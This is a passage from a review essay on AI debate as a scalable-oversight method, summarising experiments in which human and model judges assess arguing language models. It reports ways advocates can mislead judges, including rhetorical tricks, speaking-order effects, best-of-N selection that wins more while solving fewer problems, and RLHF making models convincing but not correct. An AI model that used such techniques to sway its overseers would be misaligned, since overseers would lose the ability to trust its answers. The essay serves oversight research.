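Few judges have an opinion about a story they have never read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease, 121 in all. Two copies of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true or false for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the consultancies, a single copy defended an answer picked at random. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements:

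| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the sceptics' gap could be due to chance. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the others, so their general view of the pandemic had not made them much worse at judging these claims. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether debate can correct people whose worldview inclines them to the wrong answer. All 896 judgements came from 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 896 independent judgements would be.

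The consultancy results show how much weight people gave a lone advocate. Based on the published counts, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended the wrong one. The consultant's case multiplied the odds in favour of its randomly assigned answer by about 3, compared with about 2 for Claude's case in the quiz.

On these figures, whether debate is worth the trouble also depends on how often a consultant would choose the right answer. If people reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, consultancy would match debate's 70% when the consultant was right about 70% of the time. A judge who always agreed with that consultant would do equally well.

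Judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right after debates, and a worse one after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

### Unfamiliar science

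In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed the decisions of a larger group of 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. This choice showed whether their general belief was true or false. They then chose between two specific statements. In the supersonic example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

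The participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The participants then answered the specific question again. A separate group questioned a lone consultant instead.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) before reading to 57.6% (53 people) afterwards, a change that is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

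These are two separate before-and-after comparisons, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges. The debate group started ten points lower and finished nine points ahead, but with groups of this size, a nine-point final gap would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The debate group's low start also left it more room to improve. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%.

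Two further calculations from the published tables make the result seem more reliable. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and their accuracy started near 50%. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

The other calculation removes the effect of the starting point by looking separately at people who began right and people who began wrong:

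| Experiment | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (324 people) | 16% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In both experiments, people who began with the wrong answer corrected it about as often after a consultancy as after a debate. Debate did better because far fewer people abandoned a right answer. This is probably because a judge who starts out right always has a debater defending her answer, whereas in half of all consultancies the only advocate argues for the wrong one. Much of debate's lead therefore depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. The protocols in the second experiment also differed in that consultancy judges asked questions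 while debate judges read a finished transcript.

People who held the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, though the group was too small to rule out chance. More than half of them still answered wrongly after reading the debate. The rules may have made their task easier than it would be in practice. Carro and colleagues required the dishonest debater to argue from the false general statement, so in the example it had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, which its opponent could refute by mentioning Concorde. An advocate free to choose its own falsehood would probably pick one harder to refute.

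Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 57 to 73. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68. High confidence after a debate was informative, since judges who reported 75 or more were right 74% of the time.

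### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting 216 of the debate readers into groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

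This is about what probability predicts. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 63% of the time. The members' general beliefs mattered much more. After the debate, the majority was right in 83% of groups where most members held the true general belief, and in 42% of the others.

Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models that took opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence again rose by five points. A developer who asks colleagues to discuss a debate may therefore make them more certain but no more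 accurate. Collecting their votes separately takes less effort and worked better in these experiments.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. The table shows how often each was right when the researchers had not told it what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
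| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are too large to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The paper's title contrasts people, who improved, with models, which mostly did not. But the larger models probably had little room to improve because they already knew many of the answers from their training. All five models were still much more accurate after the debates than the people were. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help mainly when it gives judges information they lack.

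The small models also tended to favor whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% of the time when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers told some models to hold the true general belief and others the false one. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, although both changes could be chance. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, improving from 4% to 20% with the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because each model was told to answer from its assigned perspective but also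 to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may only have been following instructions. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges profiles that resembled their human participants, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without profiles.

Judges in panels of identical models tended to conform to the majority. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, these figures became 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed several models with different demographic profiles, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the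 models from that of the profiles. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably change final accuracy, as jury theory predicts when judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Rhetoric on one side

In the debates described so far, both sides argued in much the same style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave one side an advantage in presentation. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears and the culprit's pointed heels leave marks on the carpet. The model accusing an innocent colonel could point to the large pockets in his suit.

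The researchers wrote 68 debates. In 64 of them, one side used one of four techniques: repeatedly tying its case to the facts in its opening (anchoring), using logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or writing more. The side accusing the culprit used each technique as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. The 369 participants each read one debate, but not the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

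People chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it used one of the techniques, and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using a technique. Sampling error leaves a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. Using a technique multiplied a side's odds of being chosen by about 1.4. The techniques had no connection with guilt, so they would not have changed the odds with a judge who saw through them (a ratio of 1).

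The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people saw each technique. The estimate for length is also harder to interpret, since the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason and a judge who responds to that is not necessarily making a mistake.

The researchers showed each debate to six language models and kept it only if the technique moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and none the other way. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a language model, and ordinary jargon or padding might do less. A developer should still take the figure seriously, because an advocate that uses best-of-N selects its arguments in much the same way.

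Accuracy was about 51% both with and without the techniques. The techniques did not lower it on average because they helped the true side as often as they hurt it. But 51% is barely better than guessing between two suspects, and the experiment cannot show whether the debates helped because no group judged the cases without one. Confidence was not a useful signal either, although it had been for Carro and colleagues. Judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time.

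Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But each story was always debated in the same order, so the comparison is between two stories in which the correct side spoke first and two in which it spoke second. The first two stories may have been easier to judge.

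The same problem affects the suggestion that judges would do better by relying on physical evidence. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of the difference came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. People who relied on physical evidence were also still susceptible to rhetoric, since they chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

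### What the judges knew about the debaters

None of these debate studies measured how far people discount an advocate because it was trained to win. That would require telling some judges about the training and not telling others. The studies varied the protocol, the style of argument or the judges' prior beliefs.

In the studies by Parrish, Michael and Rahman and their colleagues, the format put two advocates on opposite sides, so at least one had to defend a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the primary objective and that they must never concede. When the debate appeared, the human judges read which debater argued for which statement, but nothing about what either stood to gain. Participants in the detective experiment knew that one side was accusing the real culprit, and the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict.

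A warning might have little visible effect in a debate. Suppose a judge begins at 50–50, gives one side's case a likelihood ratio of 9 and the other's a ratio of 4, and then discounts both by taking their square roots. Her odds in favor of the stronger side fall from 9/4 to 3/2. She reaches the same verdict with less confidence, so an experiment that recorded only verdicts would miss the discount. But if she began with a firm opinion, discounting both sides would make her more likely to keep it, whether or not it was right.

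The detective experiment offers some indirect evidence about discounting. After the verdict, 30% of the people who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Perhaps they noticed the rhetoric and gave it less weight. But they may also have picked a side first and then described the other as biased. Nearly half of those who read an unmanipulated debate also reported bias. People who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate in their verdicts as those who didn't (52% correct, compared with 51%), and people familiar with a technique were no less susceptible to it.

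In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues did tell participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In their first experiment, showing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the second, people grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Asking people to check a claim is evidently not enough if they look mainly for confirmation. Participants knew nothing about a motive to persuade, so this study does not fill the gap either.

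### Debaters that have never learned from their judges

The AI debaters in these experiments were ordinary models following instructions. Verdicts did not change how they argued, so they had no chance to learn judge hacking. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases, not the worst cases an adversary could find. The detective experiment shows that people respond to certain techniques, but not whether a model would learn to use them.

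Training could also improve verdicts, because honest debaters might stop making the mistakes that caused nearly half the errors in the 2023 debates. Both debaters would probably learn the same rhetoric, so its effects might cancel out unless it worked better for false claims than for true ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave each technique to only one side, so the 8.6-point effect they found may overstate the effect when both sides use the same techniques.

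Short debates also exclude some of the hardest cases, because an advocate limited to three turns of 100 words has little room for an obfuscated argument like those in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. Carro and colleagues' questions were difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, and one well-chosen fact could settle many of them.

The judges would change during training too. Each participant in the two 2026 debate experiments judged one debate and got no feedback before giving a verdict. People who judged hundreds might learn to recognise the debaters' habits, as participants in the quiz began to do with Claude after a few questions. A model can change its habits in response, so an experimenter would have to keep checking verdicts against known answers as the judges and the model adapted to each other.

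## Experiments with weaker models judging debates

A model can judge thousands of debates in the time a person needs for a few, so a company that trained advocates on verdicts would probably get most of those verdicts from models. The first model judge was a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained in 2018 to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly selected pixels. Two advocates that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing one pixel at a time to the classifier.

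The judge was a classifier that had to identify a digit from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when six pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when the advocates chose them. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The advocates could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. The judge made no allowance for the advocates' motives and treated each pixel as if it had been chosen at random. This did little harm because each advocate could reveal what the other left out.

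### From pixels to quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a similar game with language models. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. One answer was right, and the other was the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting. The judge had not seen the story. Each advocate spoke three times, using at most 150 words each time. A consultant arguing alone could use 300 words at a time, so the judge read about as much as in a debate.

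Quotations played the part of the pixels. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
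| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed more than half of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story.

The model was a poor judge of lone advocates. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that a judge, apparently the same one, believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Together with an accuracy of 54%, that would mean it agreed with about 94% of consultants defending the right answer and 86% of those defending the wrong one. Its agreement would then favour the consultant's answer by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09.

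The human judges did much better, but Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, so the judges were not typical members of the public. Their mistakes in consultancies usually happened because they failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. If their questions turned up nothing, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

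### Why persuasive advocates helped

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as advocates become more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two advocates have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first one's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

An advocate rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of debates, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%. Each advocate defends both answers to every question, so none gains from being given the easier side. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, so a developer could rate advocates on questions whose answers nobody knows.

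When the answers are known, researchers can also give each model separate ratings for defending right answers and for defending wrong ones. The first rating minus the second is the model's truth advantage. If a judge is right in 76% of debates between two copies of a model, that model has a truth advantage of about 200 points.

The researchers produced advocates of different strengths using best-of-N sampling, in which an advocate wrote up to 32 drafts and a model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In other versions, a second model criticised a draft and the advocate revised it. Revision helped less than choosing among drafts, and writing more than 16 drafts did not help further.

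Across 20 versions of four models, more persuasive advocates had larger truth advantages, and debates between copies of them led to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so searching for better drafts helped the wrong side more.

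An invented example shows why searching can have opposite effects. As in the earlier example, suppose an argument for a true claim passes the judge's check 60% of the time, and an argument for a false one passes 30% of the time. The judge hears both sides, picks the one whose argument passes, and tosses a coin if both pass or both fail. If each side writes one draft, she is right 65% of the time. If each side writes 16, both almost always find one that passes, so she does barely better than chance.

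Suppose instead that 5% of drafts for the right answer contain a quotation that settles the question, while no draft for the wrong answer can contain one. If the judge guesses at random whenever she sees no such quotation, she is right 52.5% of the time with one draft per side and 78% with 16. Searching through more drafts helps her if it turns up evidence the other side can't match, but hurts her if both sides can eventually pass her test.

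The arguments in the experiment partly fit the second case. Stronger advocates used more and longer verified quotations. In the debates that people judged, the most common cause of mistakes, present in 67% of them, was that the advocate of the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question.

### What the words added to the quotations

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by having GPT-4-Turbo judge cases from quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. In both debate and consultancy, it was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the advocates' explanations to the quotations therefore made the judge less accurate, because the explanations helped the wrong side more than the right one.

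The experiment suggests that GPT-4-Turbo would have done better if it had ignored whatever it could not check instead of weighing the explanations. But deleting the explanations from an ordinary debate might not help as much, because an advocate that can only quote may pick different passages from one that can also explain them. Khan and colleagues kept the explanations in the main experiments because people find debates easier to read with them.

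The program guaranteed only that the quoted words were in the story. An advocate could quote a character who was lying, or stop just before a sentence that reversed the meaning. In a debate, the opponent could quote that sentence. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to settings where advocates can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, they warn, the advocate of the wrong answer could invent another story.

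### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A judge who can't see the story has to depend on the advocates, but a developer supervising a very capable model may see the whole program and still not understand it. In Khan and colleagues' preliminary tests of this second situation, GPT-4 was usually less accurate after reading a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from debates between copies of GPT-4.

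Kenton and colleagues ran a larger study, with nine sets of questions and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying ability judged. On questions about an article hidden from the judges, all but the weakest judge again answered more accurately with debate than without help. Judges were more accurate still when given the article.

On questions in mathematics, science and logic where nothing was hidden, debate beat consultancy but added little or nothing to what the judge could do alone. The results depended on the judge:

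| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the advocates | Worse |

More persuasive advocates also helped judges less than they did in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Letting an advocate choose the best of four drafts raised its rating but not the judge's accuracy. Every model was better at defending right answers than wrong ones, but when nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow as models became more persuasive.

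### Letting the advocate choose its side

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy and a similar form of debate, in which one advocate defends the answer it would have given itself. To do this, they selected the debates and consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model's own answers were right 88% of the time on questions about hidden articles, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on questions with images.

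Judges believed a lone advocate (a setup called consultancy) about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, they accepted right answers a little less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. On questions about hidden articles, the drop in accepting right answers outweighed the gain in rejecting wrong ones, so consultancy produced more accurate verdicts overall.

A judge's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate picks the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is 84% accurate, while a judge who accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones is 75% accurate. Yet a developer learns nothing new about the advocate's answer from the first judge's agreement, which has a likelihood ratio of 1. The second judge's agreement has a ratio of 1.6. In training, the first judge would reward all of the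 advocate's mistakes and the second would reward half of them.

The second judge could do better by also considering how often the advocate picks the right answer. She would then reject its answer only when the opponent's case was strong enough to outweigh that record, which would make her at least as accurate as someone who always agreed with the advocate. A developer can estimate this record from questions with known answers, but the estimate may not apply to harder questions.

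### Critics that may agree

Elasky and colleagues studied debates between a proposer and a critic, like the debate about the patch, with a weaker model as the judge. The critic is a copy of the proposer and may agree with the solution, so it doesn't have to attack a correct answer.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from patterns in coloured grids. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying right answers and wrong answers, and so penalises judges that accept everything. One judge accepted every answer from a lone proposer and was 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 was only 37.8 out of 100.

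Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. One of these gains, for a pair of Qwen models, fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairs gained nothing measurable. In June 2026 a revised version of the accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three sets of results on mathematics problems. The table compares judges who saw only the answer, judges who also read the proposer's defence of it, and judges who read a full debate:

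| Task | Advocates and judge | Answer only | With the proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
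| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

In mathematics, reading the proposer's defence lowered all three judges' scores by 7 to 11 points. Comparing debate only with consultancy therefore makes debate look more useful than it was. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points more after a debate than after a consultancy, but no more than when it saw the answer alone.

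A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate because debate makes judges agree less often. The authors then published ordinary accuracy figures. For the three pairs that had benefited in the original experiments, debate was between 7.6 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate than consultancy, so the benefit doesn't depend on using macro-F1.

### Checking an objection or repeating it

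In the two original pairs that gained nothing, the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from it.

The pairs also differed in how the judge used the critic's opinion. The researchers reviewed the judges' written verdicts to see whether each judge had worked anything out for itself or had only summarised what the advocates said. The table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict on the code and logic problems had done some checking:

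| Judge | With the answer only | With the critic's opening speech added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

The last two judges, which gained nothing from debate, mostly stopped checking once they had a critic's opinion to report.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which a critic's objection helped the judge reach the right verdict. The task was to build a tree, a structure in which every point except the root has one parent, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given number. For a tree with three points, the smallest possible sum is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below 3. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed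 out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three points with a sum of 3, and rejected the program.

In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that included this input, but it did not follow what the code would do. The table described a special rule for 0 that was not in the program, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

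An objection that the judge only repeats is no more reliable than the critic is in general. But the judge doesn't need to discount a failing input it has traced correctly, as with the file that crashes the program.

The revised post concludes that even the successful judges probably often accepted the critic's opinion without checking the solution themselves, although they were instructed to check it. For Qwen3.5-35B, judge recall (normally the share of right answers that a judge accepts) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong.

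Some of the drop may instead be due to difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which judges would also find harder without a critic. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models and may have shared blind spots. Still, a judge can appear to check in 97% of its correct verdicts and also reach many wrong ones by following the critic. The review of written verdicts would not show this, because the published rates cover only correct verdicts.

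Deferring to these critics was often reasonable, because they were better than the judge and free to agree with the proposer. The reader who criticised the scoring also said that such a protocol is closer to an elaborate grading system than to an adversarial debate, and the authors accepted that it was not adversarial. A judge that learned to copy these critics would be misled if it later faced one that gained from every rejection.

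Telling the Qwen judge to be more sceptical did not solve the problem. According to Elasky and colleagues, the original instructions encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more right answers without catching many more wrong ones. Under simpler instructions, its score after a consultancy rose, while its score after a debate hardly changed.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges who reasoned step by step before giving a verdict did no better than those who didn't, and sometimes did worse. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the advocates' good reasoning with their own poor reasoning. Checking an objection helps only if the judge can do it well. For the most capable judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one good objection was enough, and leaving out all the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the scores.

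### A few checks can be worse than none

A judge may also check the wrong thing. In one small experiment in 2026, copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) debated questions about three invented worlds. The advocates had a full description of the world. The judge had none, but could ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the dishonest advocate won:

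| Questions the judge could ask | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With up to 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

The larger judge's extra mistakes mostly came from wrong or misleading answers to its questions. For instance, it asked whether an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said the organisation had paid and did not mention a dispute, but the model answering the question said no. This damaged the honest advocate's case even though the advocate's main point was true.

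The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest advocate and then trusted that advocate's conclusion. A judge that has verified a claim no longer needs to discount it, but still needs to discount the argument built on it. A verified claim is no evidence for the advocate's answer if it would be true whether or not that answer was right.

Judges with no questions did surprisingly well, given Khan and colleagues' warning about unverified arguments. But nobody measured how often the judges could guess the right answer without reading a debate, and the dishonest advocates may have been poor liars.

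### Choosing the solutions that win

All these experiments measure verdicts, but a developer who wants to train a model with debate cares more about whether rewarding it for winning will improve its answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* estimates this without any training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the proposer's chance of winning.

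The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of *n* solutions, for any *n*. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom out of N, the chance that best-of-*n* selects it is:

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

For n = 1, each of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being chosen. For n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance, and one of the top ten is chosen 89% of the time. The critic chooses its critiques in the same way, but favors those that make the proposer most likely to lose.

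On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic reversed the effect: stronger selection then produced more correct solutions, and a rebuttal from the proposer improved results further. On grid puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic helped, but adding a rebuttal made the proposer win more often while solving fewer problems.

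Giving the proposer more computation to think could not explain the improvement on programming and grid problems, but on the proofs it worked better than debate.

Having the critic select its most damaging critique, rather than use its first, made almost no difference. The critic's presence helped, but the results showed no clear benefit from competition between two increasingly skilled opponents. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it covered only 28 questions and its estimates became less precise as selection grew stronger. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic might matter only after the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

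To save money, the researchers also did not let the critics think privately before responding. A critic often claimed to have found a flaw, concluded that it was not one, claimed another, and only later found a real mistake. By then, according to Arcadia Alignment, the judge was very suspicious of the critic. This suspicion is reasonable if the judge can go only by the critic's record, but it also leads the judge to dismiss a valid objection.

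### Stronger advocates and weaker judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how debate changes as the ability gap between judge and advocates grows. They rated models separately as judges and as advocates, and compared these ratings with a general rating based on people's preferences between chatbots. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. The advocates' general ability made little difference to how often the judge was right. On one of the other three sets, neither the judge's nor the advocates' ability mattered much.

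When both advocates improve, their persuasive skills may largely cancel out. That would be better for the judge than consultancy, where a single advocate improves with no opponent, but less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger advocates make judges more accurate.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of success when a trusted model supervises one rated 400 points higher, possibly through a series of intermediate models. For debate, they estimated 51.7%, much higher than for the other kinds of oversight they tested, and the chance fell as the gap widened. But a judge who tossed a coin to choose between two answers would be right half the time, so the figure doesn't show that such a judge learns much from the debate.

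### Advocates that have only been told to win

Like the AI debaters that argued before people, the debaters in these experiments had not been trained on judges' verdicts. Their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, which made it harder for them to defend a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out errors in their own case, especially on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Changing the instructions did not prevent this.

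Such concessions make debate look better than it is. If every advocate of a wrong answer conceded, the judge would always be right. But the advocates would only be revealing what they already knew, so they would be no help on questions they were mistaken about. Part of the truth advantage in these experiments may therefore come from the models' reluctance to lie rather than from the difficulty of lying well, and a model trained to win could lose that reluctance.

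Best-of-N makes prompted advocates more like trained ones, but it can only select from what a model already writes. Suppose a misleading trick appears in one draft in 10,000. An advocate that writes 16 drafts has a 0.16% chance of producing it, so an experiment with several hundred debates would probably not reveal it. Arcadia Alignment also selects the best drafts for each question separately, so its method can't show whether a model would learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others.

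The judges' weaknesses are more likely to carry over to training than their successes are. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favored longer arguments even when they were worse and sometimes, against its instructions, accepted quotations marked as unverified. Like the small judges in Carro and colleagues' debates, it could also change its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers limited these effects by capping the number of words and judging every debate in both orders. They could do so because they already knew about these weaknesses, whereas training may reward an advocate for finding ones that nobody has noticed.

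## Training runs in which advocates are rewarded for winning

Researchers have trained models to win a judge's approval both with a single advocate and with a critic that argues against it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, was an early warning. It found that ordinary training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more correct, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone.

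### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

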